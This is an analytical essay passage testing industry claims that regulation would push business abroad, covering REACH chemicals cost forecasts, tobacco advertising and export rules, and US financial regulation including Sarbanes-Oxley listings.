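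In February 2003 Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, held a one-day conference on the study. Economists from several leading German research institutes attended and objected to nearly every stage of the calculation. The agency published the results as *Methodological problems of assessing the economic impacts of EU chemicals policy*.

The interviews were a weak basis for national figures. Figures for a whole industry came from one to three people, and sometimes the same person answered for several industries. The study concentrated on industries that seemed especially afraid of the law. Some interviewees misunderstood it, and all had a reason to exaggerate.

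The industry factor treated ratings as if they were measurements. If one manager rates competition in his industry as 4 and another rates hers as 2, the first industry will not necessarily lose twice as much output when costs rise. The three ratings also overlap, because an industry that must stay near its customers cannot easily move abroad. Adding them up can therefore count the same risk twice.

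In the consultants' "clouds" scenario, delays accounted for up to 90% of the lost production. The study assumed that production fell in proportion to the share of a product's life taken up by registration. If registration took one year and a product sold for five years, a fifth of its production would be lost. But companies could keep selling existing substances while they prepared their registrations. The experts thought delays would matter mainly for substances that needed authorisation, in industries such as electronics where products change quickly.

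The consultants also compared Germany after REACH with Germany before it, rather than with what would have happened without the law. About a third of the substances in use would probably have been replaced within ten years anyway, and many low-value ones were due to disappear whatever the EU did.

Neither BDI nor Arthur D. Little is on the list of participants, so the study had no obvious defender among them. The experts still praised its detailed work on textiles, and most thought it was right to start from individual companies. But they concluded that its figures for lost output and jobs "cannot be validated". This conclusion came five months before Voscherau publicly took up the same theme and seven months before the three leaders wrote their letter.

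### The Commission's own estimate

The Commission's final proposal, published on 29 October 2003, exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics, and reduced the data required for substances made in quantities of one to ten tonnes. According to Leblond, these and other changes cut the Commission's estimate of the direct cost from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion over eleven years. The industry had therefore won a large concession before the European Parliament began work on the text.

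The early forecasts are harder to judge because the EU never adopted the plan they assessed. The 2004 version of BDI's study already took the concessions into account and still predicted at least a million lost jobs, which weakens any argument that BDI's warnings prevented the damage.

To estimate the effect on companies that buy chemicals, the Commission modelled how a producer would decide whether to register a substance. If registration costs €50,000 and the substance earns €20,000 a year, the producer recovers the money in two and a half years and will probably register. If the substance earns €2,000 a year, this takes twenty-five years, and the producer will drop it unless customers agree to pay more. On this basis the Commission expected companies to withdraw 1–2% of substances, which made up 0.5% of the market by value.

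European Sources Online gives the resulting cost to the buyers as €2.8–3.6 billion, or €4.0–5.2 billion if replacements proved hard to find. These figures include the registration costs that producers would pass on. In 2004, Mercer forecast a loss of €28 billion for France alone, more than five times the Commission's highest figure for the whole Union.

The Commission had an interest too, since it was defending its own proposal. It assumed that companies would share their test results and that computer models would replace many animal tests, and it warned that slow progress with the models could add €0.9 billion to the cost. According to Nordbeck and Frohwein, Cefic expected testing and registering 30,000 substances to cost €7–10 billion. On the day of the proposal, the employers' confederation UNICE complained in *REACH* (2003) that there was still no comprehensive impact assessment. A simulation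 by companies and authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia that autumn supports part of this complaint. Ostertag and colleagues report that most of the companies that found REACH especially burdensome could not have assessed their products to the required standard on their own.

### What companies paid

Consultants evaluated the law for the Commission in 2012. According to ChemSec, they put the cost of registration at about 1% of firms' annual turnover and found no sizeable effect on the prices of consumer products.

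A cost of 1% of sales is much more than the Commission had predicted. The economist Frank Ackerman, whom ChemSec also cites, calculated that a total cost of €3.5 billion would raise the industry's prices by about one-sixteenth of 1%. If that cost is spread over eleven years, his figures imply annual sales of roughly €500 billion, 1% of which is €5 billion. Even if firms paid this only once, registration had already cost more than double the Commission's estimate of €2.3 billion, with six years of deadlines still to come. If they paid it every year, the overrun was many times larger. The firms in the evaluation may have been unusually affected, so the exact size of the overrun is uncertain, but **the Commission's estimate of the direct cost was probably too low**. Cefic's estimate of €7–10 billion may have been closer, even though it was for an earlier, stricter plan.

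The forecasts of national ruin were far too high. If registration had destroyed a million German jobs by making chemicals expensive or unobtainable, consumer prices should have shown some sign of it. In 2012 a BASF vice-president, Ronald Drews, told a journalist that REACH was in the end "worth the money". BDI wrote in its *Chemicals policy guidelines 2025* (2025) that REACH "works well" and sets the world's highest safety standards, though it saw room for improvement. BDI would be unlikely to write this if its members had lost even a tenth of the jobs it once predicted REACH would destroy.

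So the industry seems to have been roughly right that compliance would be expensive but badly wrong about the consequences. Its error lay in how it got from companies' costs to national losses, which the German study had estimated using ratings and extrapolation.

An average can hide serious harm to small firms. In 2000, firms with fewer than 250 employees made up more than 95% of the EU chemical industry but only 30% of its production. Many of them sell specialised substances in small amounts. A €50,000 registration adds €1 per kilogram to the cost of the first year's output for a firm that makes 50 tonnes, but one cent per kilogram for a firm that makes 5,000. For this reason, the Commission reduced the data requirements for small tonnages. It also expected that REACH might push some small specialists out of the market.

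Some products did leave the market. ChemSec reports that in a 2012 survey, 44% of responses mentioned withdrawing products after the EU put an ingredient on its list of substances of very high concern, 43% mentioned attempts to reformulate, and 25% mentioned work on new substances. These figures can't be used to test the Commission's forecast that 1–2% of substances would disappear, because they concern a short list of dangerous substances that the law was meant to discourage. They suggest that REACH redirected some research. It is less clear whether it increased innovation overall, since chemists can't work on other inventions while they are replacing a banned solvent.

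The benefits depend even more on forecasts. A 2005 study by Sheffield University for a trade union institute estimated that REACH would cut the cost of work-related asthma, lung disease and skin disease from €170 billion to €78 billion over thirty years. Nordbeck and Frohwein cite a wider study in which the avoidable costs up to 2020 range from €4.8 billion to €283.5 billion. At the bottom of that range, the benefits would barely have covered the Commission's estimate of the direct cost, and would have fallen short if that cost was twice as high. Almost anywhere else in the range, they would have exceeded the cost.

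### Europe's shrinking share of the world market

Europe's share of world chemical sales has fallen steeply since the debate over REACH, but that alone doesn't confirm Voscherau's prediction, because a share can fall without any loss of business. Suppose the world buys 100 tonnes of chemicals a year and Europe sells 28 of them. If China then begins to use another 100 tonnes a year, all made in new Chinese plants, Europe still sells 28 tonnes but its share halves to 14%. Europe could also lose customers if those plants later export their surplus, but this could happen with or without REACH.

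Europe's chemical industry was also growing slowly before REACH existed, so the law cannot have caused that earlier slow growth. According to the Commission, in the years before 2003 chemical output grew by about 1.3% a year in Germany and a little over 2% in Britain and Italy, compared with 4.1% in the United States. However, Europe's trade surplus in chemicals was still rising at the time, so the industry was not yet in general decline.

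Energy prices fit the most recent losses better than regulation does. Chemical plants burn oil and gas for heat and use them as raw materials, so they suffered badly when European energy prices rose after 2021. BDI's *Industry Report December 2025* (2025) forecast a fourth straight year of falling German manufacturing output, which means the fall began in 2022, fifteen years after REACH took effect and four years after the last registration deadline. The report describes European chemicals and car manufacturing as still in recession. GWS's *Situation and risks facing the chemical industry*, part of a project for the German environment agency, lists weak demand at home and abroad and fluctuating energy prices alongside environmental and climate rules.

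None of this proves that REACH had no effect. As a rough calculation, suppose it raised the price of every European chemical by 1%, and European firms lost 5% of their sales as a result. A share of 28% would fall to 26.6%. This probably exaggerates the loss from higher prices, because importers to Europe have to register too. But it leaves out the harm to customers who can no longer buy a substance they need, and the possibility that companies facing several new rules at once will build their next plant elsewhere.

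A proper test would compare Europe's losses across products and markets. If REACH was a major cause, the losses should be worst in specialised chemicals made in small amounts, where registration costs the most per kilogram, and in export markets where rivals don't have to register. If energy was the main cause, they should be worst in bulk products such as ammonia, which take a lot of gas to make. The 2012 evaluation came too early to settle this. It supports a modest effect on costs but does not justify blaming REACH for most of the fall.

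### The planned revision

The Commission has since planned to revise REACH as part of its wider Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, and the industry has made the competitiveness argument again. Cefic's *Upcoming EU chemical legislation puts Europe’s fourth largest manufacturing industry* warned that the strategy could affect as many as 12,000 substances. Cefic's *Economic analysis of the impacts of the EU Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* put the possible loss from one part of the strategy at €47–80 billion in turnover a year.

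As in 2002, consultants produced the estimate before the Commission had assessed its own options, so they had to guess what the rules would say. Large losses of turnover are easier to believe in the new forecast than in the old one, because a ban removes a product from sale, whereas registration only makes it more expensive. But lost turnover is not the same as lost national income, and a company that stops selling one solvent may sell its customers another.

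BDI (2022) made a narrower and better argument about animal testing. If Europe adopts test methods that other countries do not recognise, companies will have to pay for both the new tests for Europe and the old ones for foreign regulators, and no animals will be saved. Europe can avoid this by agreeing on test methods with other governments, without giving up the safety data.

By 2025 the debate had moved towards reducing the burden of the existing law. In its 2025 guidelines, BDI welcomed the aim of making REACH simpler and more efficient, but had reservations about how the EU might do this. The industry was by then in a recession, which strengthened its case for relief regardless of what had caused the recession.

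## Tobacco: Formula One advertising and cigarettes made for export

Foreign competition played only a minor part in the tobacco industry's case against regulation. For decades the companies mainly disputed the science. In 2000 a British House of Commons committee reviewed the positions of five large cigarette makers. According to *Trust Us*, a history by the anti-smoking group ASH, the committee concluded that the companies had attacked the scientific consensus until doing so made them look ridiculous.

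The industry's other arguments were mostly domestic too. *Reactions to Public Smoking Reductions* reproduces a confidential Philip Morris list of points to make at American hearings on smoking in public places. One was that bans discriminate against women, disabled people and blue-collar workers. Another was that banning smoking on aircraft would cause fires.

Most tobacco rules treat domestic and imported cigarettes alike, so they give foreign rivals no advantage. The competitiveness argument applies only where something can move abroad, such as a travelling sport or a factory that makes cigarettes for export.

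### The Formula One exemption

Tobacco companies were major sponsors of Formula One in the 1990s. The European Union was considering a ban on tobacco advertising, which Autosport calls a direct threat to the sport. Britain's Labour Party promised its own ban before it won the 1997 election.

On 16 October 1997 the new prime minister, Tony Blair, met Bernie Ecclestone, who ran Formula One's business, and Max Mosley, president of the FIA, its governing body. Mosley told him that a Europe-wide ban on tobacco advertising would force the sport to move to Asia, where few countries restricted it, and that Britain would suffer most, according to Marketing Week's *Government waves white flag over F1*. Within hours, Blair demanded a change of policy, according to The Times' *Secret papers reveal Tony Blair's F1 tobacco deal*. Pitpass' *Blair Ecclestone F1 and Tobacco the truth emerges* quotes a letter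 of 24 October in which Blair's office wrote that he wanted "a permanent exemption for Formula One" and a voluntary agreement with the FIA. The government announced the exemption in November.

The government's main justification for exempting Formula One was that British jobs would otherwise follow the races abroad. An editorial in the medical journal BMJ, *UK government fails its first test on public health*, reports that qualified commentators found this claim "threadbare". The public health minister, Tessa Jowell, also told Parliament that the exemption would reduce tobacco advertising, because if races moved to countries without advertising rules, British viewers would still see the cars on television, with bigger logos. This was the better argument, because broadcasts cross borders easily, but engineering workshops do not have to move when races do.

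The press then revealed that Ecclestone had given Labour £1 million in January, before the election. According to *Bernie gets his money back* (1997), Labour returned the money on the advice of Sir Patrick Neill, chair of the official committee on standards in public life. Ecclestone said he had never sought favours in return.

The Independent reports that senior health officials suspected as early as June that someone had influenced the prime minister's office. The health secretary's memo to Blair on 17 July already included a Formula One exemption among its options, three months before Mosley made his case in person. So the warning about Asia may have mattered less than the timing suggests. The donation might help explain why Blair listened, but it has no bearing on whether the races would have moved.

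### Where the races and the teams went

The scandal forced the government to give up the exemption, according to ASH's *Big tobacco F1*. The EU's own ban, agreed in December 1997, still left out Formula One, Macau Daily Times reports. The European Court of Justice struck that law down in 2000, and the EU adopted a weaker one in May 2003. Tobacco sponsorship of races in Britain and the rest of the EU became illegal at the end of July 2005. Ferrari kept its contract with Philip Morris for years afterwards but eventually removed the Marlboro branding from its cars.

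Before then, Ecclestone had carried out the threat on a small scale. He left Belgium, which had banned tobacco sponsorship, off the 2003 calendar and dropped Canada from the 2004 draft, blaming advertising restrictions both times, but both countries held races in 2004. Ecclestone had great power over where races took place, so Mosley's warning was partly a threat the sport could choose to carry out. That made the warning more credible than an ordinary forecast, but it also gave the sport a reason to issue it even if it preferred to stay.

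The race calendar seems at first to support Mosley. In 1997 Europe held twelve of the seventeen races and Asia held one, in Japan. In 2025 Europe held nine of twenty-four, while China, Japan and Singapore held one each and the Gulf states held four.

The timing suggests that the ban was not the main cause. Malaysia joined the calendar in 1999, when no EU-wide ban was in force. Abu Dhabi joined in 2009, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia in 2021, long after cigarette brands had disappeared from the cars, so the freedom to display them cannot have attracted the sport there. Governments in these countries paid large fees to host a race because they wanted tourists and prestige, and European circuits that relied on ticket sales struggled to match them. The ban more plausibly influenced the choice of China and Bahrain, which joined in 2004, when teams still had cigarette sponsorship to protect, but both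 governments also wanted tourists and prestige.

The engineering jobs, which were Britain's main concern, largely stayed. McLaren, Mercedes, Red Bull, Williams, Aston Martin and Alpine, six of the eleven teams in the 2026 season, have their main factories in England. Teams fly their cars to each race, so a Grand Prix in Bahrain doesn't require a workshop there.

One team's history shows how little the jobs depended on tobacco. Just after the exemption, Marketing Week's *BAT poised to buy Tyrrell F1 team in 300m deal* (1997) reported that British American Tobacco (BAT) was about to buy Tyrrell and spend £300 million on it over five years. BAT bought the team and later sold it. After several changes of owner, it is now the Mercedes team, which builds its cars in Northamptonshire.

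### A tar limit on exports

The competitiveness argument was much stronger against Directive 2001/37/EC, the EU's 2001 law on tobacco products. From January 2004, no cigarette sold in the EU could yield more than 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine or 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. The limits also applied to cigarettes made in the EU for export, although governments could delay this part until January 2007.

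The export limit was a purely unilateral rule. In the earlier factory example, a rule adds $2 to the cost of a product that the home firm can still sell, whereas the EU banned the product itself. If smokers in Korea wanted a cigarette with 14 milligrams of tar, a Korean factory could supply it but a factory in Southampton could not, whatever the price.

The manufacturers would not necessarily lose much, because they could supply those smokers from their own plants abroad. BAT had 81 cigarette factories in 64 countries. The main risk was to workers in Europe. In August 2000 their organisation, the Tobacco Workers Alliance, said publicly that the limit would close BAT's Southampton plant, eliminate up to 10,000 jobs across Britain and only drive production out of the EU (Dillon, 2000, *High-tar ban 'to cost Britain 10,000 jobs'*). The Alliance added that the companies had already said they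 would go on making the same cigarettes elsewhere.

BAT's chairman, Martin Broughton, wrote to the EU's health commissioner that thousands of British jobs were at stake. According to the journalist Laurence Frost, more than half of BAT's production was export cigarettes above the limits. Thornhill (2000) reported in the Financial Times that BAT said in September it might have to close two British factories.

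The British government rejected the estimates. According to Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the minister Patricia Hewitt told MPs that the hundreds of thousands of job losses the industry had predicted from an earlier tar directive "did not materialise". She also quoted BAT's claim that foreign smokers valued cigarettes made in Britain, which suggested they might accept a milder version. Hewitt was defending a policy her government supported, but she had made a fair point when she told Dillon that summer that it would be hard to separate the directive's effect on jobs from the effects of mechanisation and an existing trend towards production outside the EU.

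### What the Court decided

BAT and Imperial Tobacco challenged the directive in the British courts, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice. Their objections, set out in the court's *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), were mostly about the EU's legal powers and their trade marks. On exports, they argued that the limit was a poor way to fight smuggling because most cigarettes smuggled into the EU came from factories outside it. The German, Greek and Luxembourg governments agreed, and said that the law harmed manufacturers excessively.

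The Court upheld the export limit on 10 December 2002. It reasoned that if European factories could make cigarettes that nobody could legally sell in Europe, some would be smuggled back in. It accepted that nobody could say how large this trade was, and that smugglers mainly wanted to avoid tax. But it gave legislators wide discretion, and would have struck the measure down only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate". The Court agreed with the manufacturers on one point, that the directive's ban on words such as "light" and "mild" did not cover packets for export.

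The judgment therefore settles whether the EU could impose the limit, but not whether production would leave.

### Which factories closed

Both of BAT's British factories closed within a few years. 4NI's *500 jobs go as BAT closes Darlington factory* covers the first closure, and BAT's *Factory Closures* (2005) covers the second. The table adds closures in Cyprus (Eurofound's *BAT shuts down production in Cyprus*, 2006), the Netherlands (a BAT notice about its plant there) and Northern Ireland (a Eurofound record on Japan Tobacco's plant).

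| Factory | Planned closure | Jobs lost | Where production went | Main reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, Darlington | 2004 | 490 | Southampton; some volume had already moved overseas | Local production abroad, British costs |
| BAT, Southampton | 2007 | 530 | Asia and continental Europe | Western European costs, local production abroad |
| BAT, Cyprus | 2006 | 89 | Other BAT factories in the EU | Lost export orders, high costs |
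| BAT, Zevenaar | 2008 | 570 | Germany and Poland | Concentrating EU production in two countries |
| Japan Tobacco, Ballymena | After 2015 | 800 | Possibly Romania and Poland | Competition, tax, illegal trade |

The export limit can't explain a move to Poland or Germany, because factories there had to obey it too. Japan Tobacco did mention an EU directive, but this was the revised 2014 law, which reduced the number of pack formats the company could make.

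BAT's Southampton factory is the best test of the warning, since it exported about 90% of its output, mostly to countries outside the EU. In June 2005 BAT said it would move production of 6.2 billion cigarettes a year to Korea and Singapore to cut costs and be closer to its customers (Personnel Today, *Tobacco giant to close Southampton factory*). In July it said the whole factory would close. A spokeswoman gave three reasons: BAT's plants were running far below capacity, it was cheaper to make cigarettes near the people who smoked them, and the EU had restricted high-tar exports (Berry, 2005, *Hundreds of jobs to go as tobacco giant closes plants*).

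BAT's notice to investors allows a rough estimate of how much the directive mattered. The factory was making about 24 billion cigarettes a year, and BAT expected this to fall below 14.5 billion after the move to Asia and the "EU export ban". The move accounts for 6.2 billion of the expected fall, which leaves at least 3.3 billion, or about a third, for the ban.

However, the factory could make 50 billion cigarettes a year and was already running at 48% of capacity. The move to Asia alone would have cut this to 36%, and the ban reduced it further, to 29% or less. At 36%, the factory might well have closed anyway, as Darlington had.

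This estimate could understate the ban's effect. If the cigarettes that moved to Korea and Singapore were above the limit, BAT would have had to move or change them by 2007 regardless of cost, and it may have moved them early. BAT did not say so, but the law was settled by then, so it had little reason to.

**The warning was partly correct.** The Southampton factory closed, as the workers had predicted, and the export limit was one of the causes. But the two British closures eliminated about 1,000 factory jobs, and even with losses at suppliers, the directive probably caused only a fraction of the 10,000 job losses predicted. In 2000 BAT named the directive as the reason it might close two factories, but in 2005 its head of British operations blamed costs and local production, and the export ban appeared only in the notes at the end of the announcement.

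The industry also had a reasonable case that limiting exports was not worth the lost jobs. Smokers abroad could buy the same cigarettes from another factory, so the export limit probably prevented almost no harm. Hewitt's estimate that the directive would save 400 to 750 British lives a year did not justify limiting exports, since the limit would have applied to cigarettes sold in Britain anyway.

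There was still a moral argument for the export limit. Didier Rod, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it hypocritical to protect Europeans from these cigarettes while selling them to Africans and Asians. A government may refuse to allow a harmful trade even if someone else will take it over. The EU kept the limit for exports when it replaced the directive in 2014.

### The "dire predictions" document

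Campaigners often quote a Philip Morris executive's admission that "our dire predictions in the past rarely came true". The consumer group Public Citizen used it in *Dire Warnings About New Regulations Don't Come to Pass* (2013) to support a claim that business groups are "never right" about regulation.

The remark comes from a 40-page Philip Morris document of 8 July 1994, "CAC Presentation Number 4 Tina Walls - Introduction". Its Bates number, the serial number lawyers stamp on documents in a lawsuit, begins with 2041183751. SourceWatch's *Philip Morris on the truth about the economics of smoking bans* attributes the words to David Laufer, a marketing director. The State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents* attributes them to Walls, the company's vice-president for state government affairs, which fits the document's title better.

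The sentence is about the economic arguments that the industry used "to scare off smoking ban activity". According to Public Citizen, the industry had warned that bans would cut the profits of bars and restaurants by as much as 30%. These arguments did not involve foreign rivals, so the sentence is not evidence that the warnings about Formula One or Southampton were insincere. It also doesn't prove that the industry lied about restaurants, because people can make a forecast honestly and later admit that it was wrong.

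The presentation also warned that smokers with fewer places to smoke would smoke less, which would hurt Philip Morris's profits. So the company had a financial reason of its own to oppose smoking bans, but in public it talked about other people's businesses. Tobacco Policy Center (2017) quotes a passage in which Walls recommends state laws that would stop towns from passing their own bans, a plan that did not depend on persuading anyone about the effect on restaurants.

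Internal documents on the 2001 directive are more relevant. Tobacco Tactics' *Industry Interference and the 2001 EU Tobacco Products Directive* summarises a study of the lobbying by researchers at three British universities. BAT wrote an impact assessment with trade unions, exaggerating the job losses and ignoring the health benefits. The industry told unions that manufacturers were being "forced" to consider relocating, then encouraged the unions to raise the alarm. It also publicly argued that the directive was unlawful after receiving legal advice that it was lawful.

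That last finding is good evidence that the companies argued in bad faith about the law, but not about the factories. Their behaviour suggests that the fear for the factories was partly real. BAT, which had a large manufacturing base in the EU, fought hard, while Philip Morris felt less threatened and preferred to work with officials. BAT had more European factories at stake, and it would have had less reason to fight harder if the danger to them had been entirely invented.

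BAT also used foreign competition as an argument when no safety rule was involved. *A major lobbying effort to change and unify the excise structure*, a study of BAT's lobbying in Central America, quotes the company's internal guidance for talks on import tariffs. The guidance advised local companies to list what was at risk and to say that a 20% tariff would not keep out cheap foreign cigarettes. That may well have been true, since larger factories abroad had lower costs, but BAT gave local companies this conclusion in the same sentence that asked them for the evidence.

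## Finance: London, New York and the rules before the 2008 crisis

A bank can move a trade to another country in an afternoon by having a different subsidiary sign the contract, while BAT took about two years to close its Southampton factory and move the work. The bank's staff may not have to move. AIG, the American insurer whose near-collapse in 2008 threatened the financial system, ran a derivatives unit that traded in London under managers in Connecticut, according to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). Gensler headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, at the time of the testimony.

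In the earlier factory example, $5 of freight protected the home firm. A financial contract has no freight cost, so once a rule adds $2 to the home firm's costs, an equally efficient foreign firm can undercut it. Some business stays anyway, because companies usually sell their first shares at home, where investors know them, and customers want courts that will enforce their contracts. But the competitiveness argument starts out stronger in finance than in chemicals or tobacco. Governments also have a lot to lose, since financial firms attract foreign investment and often pay substantial taxes to their host cities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Shifting Capital of Capital* (2007).

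Financial safety rules mostly protect people outside the firm. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans, paid for with $3 from its shareholders and $97 that it borrowed. If the loans lose $10, the shareholders lose their $3, and the lenders or the taxpayers who rescue them lose the other $7. If the loans do well, the shareholders keep the profit, so they have reason to take more risk than the public would want. A rule that makes them put up $10 protects everyone else from a loss of that size, but it also reduces the shareholders' profit per dollar invested.

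Unlike river pollution, the harm from finance can return to the country that the business left. If a bank books risky trades in a foreign office, the parent company at home may still have to cover the losses.

### Leaving derivatives unregulated

A *derivative* is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a typical *swap*, one company might pay another a fixed 5% a year on $100 million and receive the market interest rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 6%, the first company gains $1 million that year. Companies negotiate most swaps privately, or "over the counter", rather than on an exchange. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, put the total underlying these contracts at $80 trillion at the end of 1998. That figure greatly overstates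 the money at risk because it counts sums like the $100 million in the example, which never changes hands and is used only to calculate the payments.

Lawyers were unsure whether some swaps counted as futures, which American law generally required people to trade on exchanges. If a court decided that a swap was an illegal future, the side that lost money on it might not have to pay. The CFTC had exempted most swaps in 1993, and in 1998 its chair, Brooksley Born, published a paper that asked whether the exemption still made sense but did not propose a rule. Banking and securities regulators and the industry objected that supervision could drive the business to unregulated places overseas, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

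Congress asked the Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, to study the question. Born had left by the time the group reported in November 1999. Its members unanimously advised Congress to exclude most swaps between "sophisticated" parties from the futures law, and warned that legal uncertainty could damage American leadership "by driving transactions off-shore". The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* notes that the industry groups seeking changes also portrayed themselves as vulnerable to foreign competition. The Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, largely followed the Working Group's advice.

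The Working Group was right that people avoid a country where their contracts might be void. But Congress could have removed the uncertainty by declaring swaps valid while requiring dealers to hold capital against them. The Working Group's case for leaving swaps unregulated therefore also depended on the claim that sophisticated parties could look after themselves. That was already doubtful, since Orange County in California had lost $1.5 billion on derivatives in 1994 and filed for bankruptcy, as Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* recounts. And even a company that fully protects itself has no reason to protect outsiders.

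The claim about foreign rivals was partly right. Gensler knew of no major country that had directly regulated this market in almost thirty years, so an American rule would have been unilateral, and some trading would probably have moved abroad. Nobody can say how much, because the CFTC never wrote the rule. Gensler, who had been a senior Treasury official when the law passed, told the inquiry in 2010 that "we should have done more".

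### Did Sarbanes-Oxley drive listings to London?

In July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its most disputed part, Section 404, requires managers to assess whether their company's internal controls keep its accounts reliable. The Act also covered foreign companies listed on American exchanges, but they could avoid it by listing in London instead.

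In February 2006 Hal Scott, a law professor, and a group of financiers discussed over dinner whether regulation and lawsuits had caused America to lose its competitive edge, according to Harvard Law School. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation grew out of this dinner. Late that year the committee concluded that the United States was "losing its leading competitive position" (quoted in Edwards and Scott, 2007, *Statement of the Financial Economists Roundtable*). In January 2007 the consultancy McKinsey reached a similar conclusion in a report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer. McKinsey forecast that American financial firms would lose $15 billion to $30 billion in revenue, according to the Cato Institute's *US Capital Markets May Be Dangerously Overregulated*.

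The members of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation had interests of their own. Its 2007 paper, *The Competitive Position of the U.S. Public Equity Market*, lists among them the heads of the investment firms Citadel and Fortress and of the auditor PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditor's interest is less clear, because Section 404 brought auditors both fees and legal risk. The London Stock Exchange, which also had an interest, advertised freedom from Sarbanes-Oxley as a reason to list there. It published a survey in which 90% of companies that had considered an American listing said the Act made London more attractive.

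The Committee's most striking figures are weaker evidence against American rules than they seem. Investment Executive's *Competitiveness of U.S. public equity market still declining* (2007) reports that 56 foreign companies left American exchanges in the first ten months of 2007, up from a dozen a decade earlier. But Insurance Journal's *U.S. Capital Markets Seen Losing Ground to Global Competitors* (2008) explains that regulators had just made it easier to leave, so some of these companies may have wanted to go for years. The Committee also found that none of the twenty largest initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in those months took place in the United States, but a large Chinese company will usually list in Hong Kong regardless of American rules.

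Zingales (2007) used a better measure in *Is the U.S. Capital Market Losing its Competitive Edge?*, a paper he prepared for the Committee. He counted only "global" IPOs, in which a company sells shares outside its home market and so has a real choice of where to list. The American share of the money raised fell from about 50% in 2000 to about 5% in 2005. The share still fell when he separated technology companies from the rest and when he left out companies from China, India and Russia.

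Zingales then compared the costs and benefits of an American listing for a company worth $750 million. Complying with the new rules would cost it about $2.1 million a year. Earlier research had found that an American listing cut the return investors demanded by about 0.9 percentage points, which would save the company $6.75 million a year. Even if every company had to pay the full $2.1 million, listing would be worthwhile for any company worth more than about $230 million, and the average company that stayed away was worth $387 million. Zingales concluded that **compliance costs alone could not explain the fall**. He also blamed fear of lawsuits, better European markets and a smaller advantage from listing in New York. Measured by value, nearly all the companies that stayed away still sold shares to large American investors through private placements, which avoided the disclosure rules and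 much of the legal risk.

He still recommended cheaper regulation, because Congress could change its own rules but not its competitors. That recommendation follows only if a rule's protection is worth less than the rule costs, and his figures on listings don't show whether it is. He put the direct loss at about $2.8 billion in fees for selling the shares, $3.3 billion a year in trading revenue and roughly $1 billion from later share sales. He called this small, though not trivial, and worried more that it was an early sign of wider decline.

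### Why small companies behaved differently

*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) studied 1,503 foreign listings on American and British exchanges between June 1995 and June 2006, by companies from 82 countries. It modelled how companies chose between the two countries based on their size, industry, home country and conditions in each market, and tested whether that choice changed after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Large companies choosing between New York and London's Main Market behaved as before. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM) became less likely to choose Nasdaq.

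They also used companies' listing choices before the Act to predict where companies would list after it. The companies that chose London when the prediction was New York were worth about $36.5 billion in total. A smaller group, worth $24.6 billion and nearly all from emerging markets, chose New York when the prediction was London. These companies may have wanted strict rules, because a company from a country with weak courts can reassure investors by submitting to American law. The study covers only companies that chose one of the two countries, so it leaves out any that the Act discouraged from listing abroad at all.

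Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets?*, asked instead whether a given foreign company became less likely to list in New York at all. Using listing records for 1990 to 2005 and a database of about 24,000 public companies, they estimated what had led companies to list before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and predicted how many should be listed afterwards. The actual number was no lower than predicted. When they based the prediction on 1997 to 2001 alone, New York fell short in 2004 and 2005, but London, which had no such law, fell short by more. The published version, *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets?* (2009), also tests whether the Act changed the benefits of listing in either city.

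The totals they collected from the exchanges look much less alarming than the Committee's:

| Foreign companies listed | 1998 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Three New York exchanges | 894 | 884 |
| London, Main Market | 466 | 334 |
| London, AIM | Fewer than 25 | 220 |

All of London's growth came from AIM, and Doidge and colleagues judge that the typical AIM company would never have listed in New York. Piotroski and Srinivasan disagree about some of these companies. They collected figures by hand on many small firms missing from the database that Doidge and colleagues used, so they could detect an effect that the other study would miss.

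A fixed compliance cost could explain why the effect appears only there. If compliance costs $2.1 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 2.8% of the value of a $75 million company, three times the saving that Zingales assumed, but 0.04% for a $5 billion company. Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, found a similar pattern among American companies. They looked at whether acquired companies went to private or public buyers, and compared them with foreign companies that the Act did not cover. The Act seems to have led small firms to leave the stock market in its first year.

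The campaign was therefore right about small companies but mostly wrong about large ones. This is a reason to make compliance cheaper for small companies, but not to weaken the Act for all companies.

### London's "light touch"

British ministers presented light supervision as one of London's advantages. A 2000 law required Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), to consider the country's competitive position. In 2005 the finance minister, Gordon Brown, promised business leaders that regulation would be limited as well as light-touch.

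London regulated foreign listings very lightly. Doidge and colleagues explain that foreign companies generally had to follow only their home country's governance rules. AIM set no minimum company size, and neither the exchange nor the regulator checked a company's documents before admitting it. The company needed only an approved adviser to vouch for it. By April 2007, large investors had complained about the quality of foreign companies in London, and the FSA was considering stricter rules.

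In every year from 1990 to 2005, foreign companies listed on New York exchanges were worth more than similar companies that were not, and they raised more money after listing. Doidge and colleagues found no such premium in London. Zingales used an earlier version of their data to calculate that the New York premium had nearly halved after 2002, but Doidge and colleagues later found no convincing sign of a fall. Either way, strict rules seem to have been one reason foreign companies listed in New York.

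American politicians nevertheless envied London. KENW's *London Is Eating New York's Lunch* (2012) reports that Bloomberg, Schumer and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, pushed for lighter regulation to make New York more like London. British officials could point to New York as the rival to beat. Both groups could be sincere, but if each city had loosened its rules to match the other, neither would have gained an advantage.

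### AIG and the bill for light rules

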